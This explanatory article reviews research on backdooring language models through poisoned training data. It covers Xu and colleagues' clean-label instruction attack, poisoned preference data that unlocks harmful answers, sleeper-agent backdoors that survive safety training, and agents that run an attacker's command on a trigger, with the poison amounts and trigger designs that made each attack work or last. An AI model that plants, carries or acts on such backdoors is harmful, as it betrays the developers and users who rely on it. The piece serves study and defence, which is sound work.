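# Jiashu Xu's "Instructions as Backdoors" and the trustworthiness of third-party training data

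## The 2023 experiment on poisoned instructions

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It gets its abilities from training data. Its developers write only a small part of that data, and the rest comes from the web, public collections, paid annotators and volunteers. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves.

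In May 2023 five researchers released *Instructions as Backdoors*, a paper about poisoning the written instructions that tell a model what task to do. In the version presented at a computational linguistics conference the following year, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in a model by changing a few instructions, without changing the texts or answers that went with them.

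Xu, the first author, was a master's student in computer science at Harvard University when the five co-authors wrote the paper. Xu has since become a research scientist at NVIDIA and has co-authored papers with its Cosmos team, which builds models that simulate the physical world for robots and vehicles. The most recent of these papers is *Cosmos 3* (2026).

### How developers train a model, and on whose data

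Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most data. In this stage, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. A model with only this training can continue a document fluently, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Instruction tuning is the usual way to teach a model to follow instructions. Developers collect tasks, pair each one with a written instruction, and train the model further on them. In a classification task, where the model sorts texts into categories, each training example has three parts. For film reviews, these would be an instruction (decide whether the review is favourable), the review itself, and a label, "positive" or "negative". Of these three parts, the 2023 attack changes only the instruction.

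Preference training often follows. People judge which of two answers to the same request is better, and developers use these judgements to train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they typically train a second model to predict the judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the second model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs.

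The later stages use much less data than pretraining but matter a good deal to the result. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news summary of the international scientific report of that name, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from refinement after the main training run.

Good instructions take a lot of work to write in quantity. Users word the same request in many ways, so developers want many wordings for many tasks, and several research groups have asked other people to contribute them. PromptSource, a public collection from 2022, offered more than 2,000 instructions for about 170 datasets. A developer who downloads such a collection has usually met few of the contributors and can't easily ask why one of them chose a particular wording. Liu, Mo and colleagues, including Xu, warned in their 2024 survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*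 that instruction tuning and RLHF rely heavily on crowdsourced data and human feedback, "which are not fully controlled".

### Poisoning and backdoors

Crude poisoning makes a model worse overall, and its developer is likely to notice. A backdoor is harder to find. It is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which is a word, sentence, instruction or topic that the attacker has chosen. Without the trigger, the model behaves much like one trained on clean data. Ordinary testing therefore tends to miss the backdoor, since testers have no reason to try a phrase that only the attacker knows.

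The attacker needs no access to the model's code. Training strengthens any pattern that helps the model predict the labels, including accidental ones. If an odd feature of the input always appears with the same label, the model can learn the association and later give that label to inputs where it is wrong.

The same mechanism can be legitimate, depending on who plants the backdoor and who knows about it. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) described how publishers could plant a backdoor in their own models, so that a secret key would make a model produce a specific text and prove who owned it. They tested this on 11 widely used models and found no effect on normal behaviour.

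An attacker who wants a model to classify hostile film reviews as positive could insert a trigger into such reviews and label them "positive". This efficiently teaches the model to associate the trigger with that label, but a person who reads the examples can spot the false labels. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example keeps its correct label, so someone who checks the labels against the texts finds no errors.

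Most clean-label attacks on text before 2023 still altered the text the model had to classify, which makes them instance-level attacks. In their instruction attack, Xu and colleagues changed only the task instruction, so an annotator who looks at a review and its label sees exactly what an honest contributor would have submitted.

### The design

Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can contribute to a training set but cannot control how the developer trains the model. They used four classification datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and HateSpeech contains forum posts, labeled hateful or not. Tweet Emotion contains tweets labeled by the feeling they express, and TREC contains questions labeled by the type of answer they call for.

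"Instructions as Backdoors" tested its attack on three families of models. Google's FLAN-T5 had already been instruction-tuned on a large mixture of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and Meta released LLaMA2 in July 2023, so the experiments on LLaMA2 must postdate the first version of the paper.

The film reviews show how the attack works. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer "positive". The attacker takes training reviews that really are positive, keeps their correct labels, and replaces the original instruction with a new one. During training, the new instruction appears only with the answer "positive". If the backdoor works, the model still answers "positive" when the attacker later gives it a negative review under the same instruction.

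The poisoned share of the training data was as low as 1%, which would be 70 examples in a training set of 7,000 reviews. Xu and colleagues put the total amount of malicious text at roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would equal 70 instructions of about 14 tokens each. One person could contribute that much text in an afternoon. Poisoning 1% of a large collection with thousands of tasks would take much more work, so the percentage from a single dataset should not be applied to an entire training corpus.

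For comparison, the researchers ran five instance-level attacks from earlier work. One inserts rare words and another inserts a fixed sentence. Two rewrite the text, either in an unusual style or with an unusual sentence structure. The fifth adds a series of words that the model comes to associate with the target label. All five also kept the labels correct, so the comparison is between places to hide the trigger.

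### What the attacks achieved

Two measurements describe a backdoor, and an attacker needs both to come out high. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

ASR = (triggered inputs that the model gives the target label) ÷ (all triggered inputs tested)

In this experiment, the count includes only inputs whose correct label differs from the target. If the target is "positive", for example, a positive review labeled "positive" would not show that the attack worked. Later studies count successes differently, especially when the output is free text and someone has to decide what qualifies, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

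Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, without the trigger:

Clean accuracy = (ordinary inputs labelled correctly) ÷ (all ordinary inputs tested)

On SST-2, the strongest instruction attack made the model label as positive about 993 of every 1,000 negative reviews that came with the trigger, compared with about 538 for the best of the five instance-level attacks. Clean accuracy stayed at 95.6%.

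That last figure is what makes the attack dangerous. A developer who tests the poisoned model on 1,000 ordinary reviews will find about 956 right answers and 44 wrong ones, as one would expect of a sound model. The developer could not tell from this test that the attack succeeds 993 times in 1,000. The 44 errors are also a rough guide to interpreting a low ASR, since even an unpoisoned model mislabels some negative reviews. An ASR of a few per cent on this dataset may therefore reflect ordinary mistakes rather than a backdoor. At 538 in 1,000, the instance-level attack was clearly working, though only about half the time.

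The advantage seen on SST-2 also held on average across the four datasets, where the strongest instruction attack reached an ASR of 95.36%, against 45.97% for the best instance-level attack. This gap of 49 percentage points is the paper's central result, and it is too large for small differences in set-up to explain.

"Instructions as Backdoors" claims in its abstract "over 90% attack success rate across four commonly used NLP datasets". This is true of the average but not of every dataset, since the rate on Tweet Emotion was 88.49%. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the argument.

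An instruction makes a much better trigger than a change to the text, and Xu and colleagues conjecture that this is because instruction-tuned models depend more on the instruction than on the text it accompanies. This is plausible, since the purpose of instruction tuning is to make the output depend on the instruction. If they are right, the vulnerability is a side effect of the property that makes the models useful, and better instruction-following could make it worse.

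The high success rates would also fit a more mundane explanation. Every review in a training set is different, while the instructions repeat, so a substituted instruction may simply be a clearer signal than an altered phrase inside a review. If so, any unusual and consistent feature of the input, not just an instruction, might work as well. "Instructions as Backdoors" offers its own explanation as a conjecture, and it should still be treated as one, because high success rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

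### Transfer to other tasks, and the question of size

A backdoor that worked only on film reviews would be a modest problem for a general-purpose model, so the researchers tested whether a model poisoned on one dataset would also misbehave on others. They gave the poisoned models the trigger on 15 other datasets, which covered a range of tasks and required generated answers. The test was zero-shot, meaning the models had no training on the new datasets. They still produced the answer they had learned from the poisoned dataset, even on unrelated tasks.

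The transfer result suggests that one poisoned dataset among hundreds could spoil more than its own task, which makes the damage harder for a developer to contain. But transfer does not always help the attacker. Wrong answers that looked normal on SST-2 can look like malfunctions on an unrelated task. If a user asks whether one sentence follows from another and the model replies "positive", someone may well investigate. A visible malfunction would still suit an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption.

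"Instructions as Backdoors" also tests a second form of reuse, called instruction transfer, in which the attacker takes a poisoned instruction designed for one dataset and uses it to poison others. This worked on many of them, so an attacker need not design a new instruction for each target. That reduces the work an attack requires, though it did not require much to begin with. The paper also tests further training, a preference-trained model, and correct worked examples placed in the prompt.

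The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. Larger models memorise rare patterns more readily and tend to follow instructions more closely, so they might be expected to be more vulnerable, but only some of the paper's comparisons show this. Comparisons between families are hard to interpret because FLAN-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA2 differ in much besides size, including their training data and whether they had already been instruction-tuned. The 2023 experiment alone does not support the general claim, made in a survey by Liu and colleagues, that models become more vulnerable to such risks as they scale.

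### Limits

The main results concern classification, where success is easy to count because the model either gives the target label or does not. But people now use language models mostly for open-ended work such as writing, programming and answering questions. The 15 transfer datasets go somewhat beyond classification, but even there the planted behaviour was to repeat a label from the poisoned task. The experiment did not show that poisoned instructions could make a model, for example, write subtly insecure code or slant a long answer.

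The models are also old. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the newest of the three families from 2023, and developers have since changed both the scale of training and what happens after pretraining. The 95% figure therefore may not apply to current commercial systems. Newer models may still be vulnerable, however, because they also learn from data that outsiders supply, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the basic mechanism has stopped working.

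The attack's most important limit is that its trigger is an instruction, so the attacker must get that instruction in front of the model when the model is used. On a website that uses a language model to remove hateful posts, for example, the operator writes the instruction and a hostile user controls only the post. A trigger hidden in the post's text would reach the model, but a trigger in the instruction would do so only if the operator happened to use the attacker's wording. The weaker instance-level attack is therefore more practical in this setting. The comparison of 95.36% with 45.97% does not reflect this difference because it covers only cases where the trigger reaches the model.

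A poisoned instruction could reach a deployed model in some settings. Anyone who can type freely into a general-purpose assistant controls the instruction, although they would often be attacking only their own session. The attack is more serious if the assistant's output goes to somebody else, for instance as a review score or a moderation decision. Developers might also copy a poisoned instruction from a public collection into their products as a convenient template, and users would then set off the backdoor without knowing. Some attacks on instruction data do not need a specific instruction to reach the model. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a topic as the trigger, so that any user who asked about it would activate the planted behaviour.

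ASR is also a poor measure of a model's safety in production. It counts only triggered inputs, so it does not measure how often triggers occur. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, an ASR of 99.3% would produce about one planted answer per 10,000 requests. That could be negligible for a film site but unacceptable for a system that screens job applications, particularly because the attacker would choose which request received the planted answer. A low ASR does not show that a model is safe either, since it covers only the triggers that the researchers tested.

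Xu and colleagues call for stronger defences against poisoning in instruction-tuned models and for more attention to the quality of crowdsourced instructions. Their experiment supports this fairly directly. The poisoned examples had genuine texts and correct labels, so a quality check of only the texts and labels would have passed every one of them.

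## How later studies cited the paper and extended it to other data

Later researchers have cited "Instructions as Backdoors" for its specific method and, more loosely, as evidence that poisoning instruction data works. Li, Liu and colleagues give it a full paragraph in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, their May 2026 survey of fine-tuning (any further training of a model after pretraining). They credit the paper with clean-label poisoning and with transfer to unseen tasks, and repeat the caution that its experiments mostly concern classification.

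Other studies cite Xu's paper more briefly. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites "Xu et al., 2023", almost certainly this paper, and one other study as evidence that instruction tuning is vulnerable. The other study, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), had already cited Xu's paper as concurrent work that aimed to lower a model's benchmark scores. It shares a co-author, Chaowei Xiao, with Xu's paper, so the two are not fully independent. Citations like these treat Xu's paper as one of several early demonstrations and tend to omit that only the instruction changed.

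### A near-replication and two criticisms

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) nearly repeated the experiment in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They used the same film reviews (SST-2), kept the labels correct, and poisoned an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model. However, they added a short phrase to the reviews and left the instruction unchanged, which makes theirs an instance-level attack.

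Raghuram and colleagues' attack worked about as well as Xu's best instruction attack. With the phrase at the end of the review, the attack success rate was 99.23%, against 9.87% for a model fine-tuned without poison. This counts somewhat against the conjecture that instructions make uniquely good triggers. But Raghuram and colleagues poisoned 181 of 6,920 reviews, or 2.6%, and found that the attack was weak with much less poison, whereas Xu and colleagues needed only about 1%. An instruction may therefore need fewer poisoned examples than a phrase in the text, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

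The phrase's position mattered, apparently because it fitted more naturally in some places than in others. Placing it at a random point in the review lowered the ASR to 63.82%, but moving it to the nearest sentence boundary brought the ASR back up to 97.37%. Using a single word from the three-word phrase achieved only 20.94%. With a different phrase, the researchers replaced one word with a synonym and still got above 95% on SST-2, so the model did not need the exact wording.

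Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT write some of the replacement instructions by showing it examples with reversed labels and asking what instruction would explain them. Raghuram and colleagues also object that the paper never showed these instructions to be more effective than other triggers, and that nothing in the procedure keeps the instructions inconspicuous. The second criticism seems to me more serious in practice, since correct labels hide the attack only from someone who doesn't read the instructions.

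### Other things an attacker can change

Three other groups published attacks on instruction tuning between May and July 2023: Shu and colleagues; Yan and colleagues, with their topic-based trigger; and Wan, Wallace and colleagues, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. The attacks differ in what the attacker alters and in what later triggers the behaviour.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What activates the behaviour |
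|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The task instruction | The same instruction |
| Wan and colleagues | Whole examples that mention a chosen phrase | The phrase, anywhere in the input |
| Shu and colleagues | The response | Nothing specific; ordinary questions suffice |
| Yan and colleagues | Responses to questions on one topic | Any question on that topic |
| Sun and colleagues | Responses to one kind of task | Any request for that task |

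Wan and colleagues wanted a model to treat any text containing a certain name as favourable. They spread 100 poisoned examples over five of ten training datasets, about 2% of the total, and tested the model on 13 classification tasks it had not seen. It misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name when the poisoned examples had false labels, and 55.6% when the labels were correct. With 400 correctly labelled poisoned examples, the second figure rose to 77.6%. Wan and colleagues used only another model's outputs and call their method gradient-free, but Li and colleagues describe it as dependent on gradients, the internal signals that guide training.

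Shu and colleagues left the instructions alone and replaced the responses. In one attack the new responses mentioned a brand, and in another they politely refused harmless requests. Neither attack uses a trigger, so strictly speaking this is poisoning without a backdoor. With between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples poisoned, the models learned both behaviors and still wrote fluently. Shu and colleagues also report almost no change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But the clean model scored only 25.39%, about what guessing would achieve with four options per question, so the test could hardly have revealed any damage.

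Yan and colleagues achieved a much larger effect by concentrating the altered responses on one topic. With 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the training data, they raised the share of negative answers about a prominent politician from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many examples raised it only to 44.5%. In the same set-up, Shu's method of spreading the altered responses over unrelated questions reached 10.5%. The effect varied by topic. Negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for a technology company, but only from 10% to 32% for abortion.

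In PoisonForge, the 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, a type of task, rather than a topic, triggers the behaviour. For example, the attacker might want every poem the model writes to mention a particular country. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model, varying the type of word inserted, whether it was one fixed word or any word from a category, and how often it appeared.

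The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 38.8% across all models and versions. For 11 of the 12 models, the most successful version exceeded 70%, and the highest ASR was 91.5%. The average is the better guide to what an attacker could expect from a first attempt, unless the attacker can test many versions beforehand, in which case the maximum is more relevant. The planted words appeared in only 0.47% of outputs on other tasks. The ASR fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs.

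The design probably favours the attacker because the 1,000 clean examples came from other tasks. Only the 10 poisoned examples showed the model how to do the target task during fine-tuning. In a collection that also held honest examples of poem-writing, those examples could weaken the effect of the poison. The 1% figure therefore understates the attacker's control over the target task.

These studies don't settle whether larger models are easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable when the attacker wanted a favourable label, but less so when the attacker wanted to ruin the output on any task. In Shu's experiments, the largest model was the most susceptible to brand mentions, while a middle-sized one learned to refuse fastest. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size. Li and colleagues re-ran several published attacks. One, designed to spread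 a backdoor between languages, failed entirely on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, despite near-perfect results reported for larger models.

### Poisoned preferences

In preference training, an attacker can corrupt the judgement of which answer is better instead of the answers themselves. Suppose a dangerous request has two answers, one that refuses and one that complies. An honest annotator marks the refusal as better. The attacker adds a trigger to the request and marks the compliant answer as better. In RLHF, the model that predicts human judgements then learns to reward refusals except when the trigger is present, and the language model can learn to comply whenever the trigger appears.

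Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used poisoned preference data to plant a single trigger word that unlocks harmful answers to any request. Such a backdoor is more powerful than one that flips a label, but they found it much harder to plant. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), summarising the work in *Homeopathic Learning*, report that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce the backdoor. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 5% would mean 5,000 false judgements, which is a lot for one contributor to supply unnoticed. Anyone who reads the answers can also see that the judgements are wrong, whereas the labels in Xu's experiment were correct.

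RLHF may be harder to poison than DPO because the attack has to work twice, first on the model that predicts judgements and then on the language model. DPO has no such intermediate model, so it might need less poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 benchmark PoisonBench as showing that attacks on preference training, including DPO, are feasible, but this does not show which method is safer.

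### Why the amount matters

Most of these studies report poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggests that an attacker must supply more of it as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models had larger training sets. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

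One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the shares are:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

Smallest model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training text

Largest model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training text

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would make the attack look far less practical than it does with 250 documents.

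Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 may not hold in every case, though. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one could require more examples. The largest model in the pretraining experiments was also small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

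In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

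Extra training does not explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. The proposed explanation is that the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show which of the two goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so adding them shows that German goes with the name.

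Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, in which *L* is the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not independent evidence for the model.

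The effect also appeared outside this unusual set-up. In one experiment, a model trained on 600 examples with outdated bird names rarely adopted a 19th-century persona. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with names still in use, the persona appeared in 71.9% of responses to prompts containing the trigger. In an experiment on models that cheat on tasks, misaligned responses under the trigger rose less, from 6.7% to 15.7%.

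For the attack to work, however, the clean data has to resemble the poison. Replacing all the ordinary number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. The attack also needed about 500 poisoned lists, even with 100,000 clean ones. The language-model experiments used only fine-tuning, on two small models, so they do not show that the same thing happens in pretraining.

These findings may also help explain the results of the 2023 experiment. It mixed poisoned reviews with many clean reviews for the same task under a different instruction, and Clarke and colleagues found that this kind of contrast helps an attacker. Whether it contributed to the high success rates is untested, but a dataset can clearly be unsafe even when only a small share of it is poisoned.

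### Whether outsiders can get the data in

Some training data is deliberately open to outside contributors. Wan and colleagues note that Super-NaturalInstructions, a large academic collection of tasks, encouraged submissions from anyone, and that OpenAI had used prompts from its customers. Shu and colleagues point to annotation projects that volunteers could join anonymously. A contributor who only writes instructions could carry out Xu's attack, but one who only labels texts could not.

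Attackers could reach pretraining data through the public web. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. That is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough to backdoor their largest model, though the estimate doesn't show that anyone has carried out such an attack. For fine-tuning, they suggest that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply data, but say the feasibility of this is less well studied.

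Attackers could also poison the training data of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. Developers train agents on records of earlier tasks, and an attacker could hide text in a web page that an agent visits while creating those records. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which altering a tiny fraction of the records planted a backdoor and also improved the agent's performance, so a developer might have mistaken the poisoned data for good data.

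In all of these attacks, researchers poisoned training data for their own experiments. Souly and colleagues state that they did not carry out an attack from start to finish. The studies show what poisoned data can do once a developer trains on it, but they do not document a case in which an outsider poisoned a crowdsourced instruction set and a developer then released a model trained on it.

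## Whether further training removes a backdoor

People who download a poisoned model often train it further on clean data, and developers who unknowingly instruction-tune a model on poisoned data usually add preference training afterwards. If this later training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned data would matter much less.

### Clean training on other tasks and on the same task

For each of their four classification datasets, Xu and colleagues took the poisoned model with the highest attack success rate (ASR) and trained it further on clean data from each of the other three. In eight of the 12 combinations, the ASR stayed above 95%. The largest fall, from 99.31% to 78.90%, came when a model poisoned on film reviews was then trained on the hate-speech data. The ASR of a model poisoned on tweets fell from 88.49% to 73.89% after training on film reviews.

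Xu and colleagues report "no significant decrease" in any combination. That is roughly true of the average ASR, which fell from about 97% to about 92%, but it is too strong for the film-review model, whose ASR fell by 20 points after the hate-speech training. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, since repeated runs varied by about 8 points. The tweet backdoor, the weakest at the start, became weaker in all three of its combinations.

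In the abstract of its first version, "Instructions as Backdoors" stated that the poisoned model "cannot be cured by continual learning", meaning further training on new tasks. The 2024 version instead describes the model as resistant to continual learning, which fits the numbers better, although one of its table captions still includes the words "cannot cure".

The test was also mild, because the new data contained neither the trigger instruction nor the task on which the model had learned the backdoor, so nothing in it contradicted the planted association. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They taught each model to decline to answer whenever a film review contained a string of rare words, then trained it on clean film reviews. The ASR fell from 100% to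 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the second and from 46% to 0% in the largest.

Cui and colleagues then chose triggers so that learning the clean task would also reinforce the backdoor. With these triggers, the ASR was still 100% in all three models after the same clean training. The attacker in this experiment had a lot of control, poisoning 40% of the training data, compared with 1% in Xu's.

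One result should worry developers who try to preserve a model's existing skills, because the data that preserved one skill also preserved the backdoor. When a model with the durable backdoor was trained on mathematics and programming alone, its attack success rate fell to 67% and its accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. With clean film reviews mixed in, its attack success rate was 100% and its accuracy was 88%.

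### Preference training

Xu and colleagues also poisoned the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2. The chat model, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was harder to poison. On film reviews, the attack success rate was 76.3% for the chat model and 96.5% for the base model. The gap was widest on hate speech, where the rates were 45.6% and 83.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that RLHF can mitigate such attacks.

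In this experiment, however, RLHF came before the poisoning. The result suggests that a chat model absorbs poison less readily, but it doesn't show whether RLHF removes an existing backdoor. A developer who instruction-tunes on poisoned data and then does preference training needs to know that. Meta had also instruction-tuned the chat model, so RLHF may not account for the whole difference.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues studied the more relevant order, in which safety training comes after the backdoor, using models they called "sleeper agents". *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) reports that Hubinger and colleagues found the backdoor can survive safety training, which may even make the model better at concealing it. Xu and colleagues had instead asked whether training for an unrelated purpose happens to erase a backdoor.

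Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found almost the opposite. They instruction-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples: 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests followed by refusals. To poison an example, they added a trigger to a harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. They report poisoning rates as a percentage of the refusal examples, so 2% means 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole set. Poisoning 2% was enough for an ASR above 90%.

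They then trained the models on clean human judgements about which answers were harmless, using either DPO or RLHF. Both methods brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero in all four models. In the smallest model, the ASR was 0% after clean DPO even when 4% of the refusals had been poisoned.

The backdoor came back when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data, using the same trigger. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100% after DPO. Poisoning the preference data had the larger effect. Poisoning 1.5% of the pairs and none of the refusals gave 92.8%, while poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs gave only 60.8%. They compare some of these attacks as ways to split a fixed budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to two different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples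 was not fixed.

RLHF gives a clearer case of poisoning at two stages working together. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs or poisoning the refusals had almost no effect alone, but doing both produced a high attack success rate in the larger models. The smallest model resisted the attack even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude from this that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor but does not eliminate it. When a backdoor is only deactivated, the model no longer shows the behaviour, but its parameters still hold some of the association and later training could bring it back, whereas a later attacker would have to start again if the backdoor had been eliminated. A developer cannot tell from an ASR of zero which has happened.

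In the combined attacks, the preference data was poisoned from the start, so the models never went through clean preference training. These runs show that poisoned preference training can preserve a backdoor that clean training would have suppressed, but they do not quite establish that a suppressed backdoor is dormant. Establishing that would require suppressing a backdoor and then reviving it.

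Sanderson and colleagues came close to such a test by running poisoned instruction tuning, then clean DPO, then RLHF on poisoned preferences. The backdoor did not return, so for this attack, clean DPO seems to have removed the backdoor rather than just deactivated it. However, the poisoned RLHF had almost no effect by itself, which made it a weak way to revive a backdoor, so the question is still open.

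An attacker would also have to poison both the instruction-tuning data and the preference data, or agree on a trigger with someone who poisons the other dataset. When two attackers used different triggers on an 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger from instruction tuning had only a small effect after DPO and no measurable effect after RLHF.

### Training agents to complete tasks

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for completing a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this kind of training on backdoored software-engineering agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. In their setup, the attacker supplies the whole model and so has much more control than someone who contributes to a dataset. When the agent reads material containing the trigger, it runs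 the attacker's command.

Before any clean training, the ASR was 100%. Training on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks reduced it to 8%, 20% and 7% for the three models, in order of size. Reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks then left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each model had 100 test inputs, so a one-point change is a single input, and the reinforcement learning had essentially no effect in this test. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning.

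An attacker who expects further training on clean data can prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues trained the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model a little more before handing it over, to make the backdoor last. The attack success rate was then 74% after the training on task records and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The results for the largest model should be read with some caution, because planting the backdoor cut the model's success rate on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who compared it with the original model would have noticed the damage without knowing about the trigger.

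### Poison from pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. That is roughly 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues found were enough to make models produce gibberish.

The later training was all clean and consisted of instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was again to run an attacker's command. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that could occur naturally on a chosen target's computers.

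Hu and colleagues ran every test prompt 32 times on each finished agent and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once. They argue that this measure suits a deployed agent, which may encounter the trigger many times. An appendix gives the success rate for a single attempt, which is closer to what the other studies measured.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
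|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% therefore corresponds to about one success in two attempts. For the rare characters, the gap between the two measures shows something else. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one hit in 32 would be:

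1 − (1 − p)³²

If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success 44% of the time. The measured figure was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. For most prompts, all 32 attempts failed.

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the runs differed widely. For the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% in the smallest model and from 24.4% to 83.5% in the middle one. It varied less in the largest model, from 87.9% to 96.7%. The average rose with model size for both triggers, but results from three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence of how commercial models would behave.

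Clean instruction tuning made this backdoor more active. In the largest model, it raised the 32-attempt figure for the file-path trigger from an average of 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0%. DPO and reinforcement learning then barely changed that figure. Hu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversational format used in the test, which instruction tuning then taught it. If so, a test of a pretrained model could miss a backdoor that clean training later activates.

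The form of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the planted rule as a fact produced the 92.7%, while example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training may overwrite a response habit but leave a false belief uncorrected. The measurements don't confirm this, because the example conversations had little effect at any stage and left hardly anything to overwrite.

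### Why the results differ

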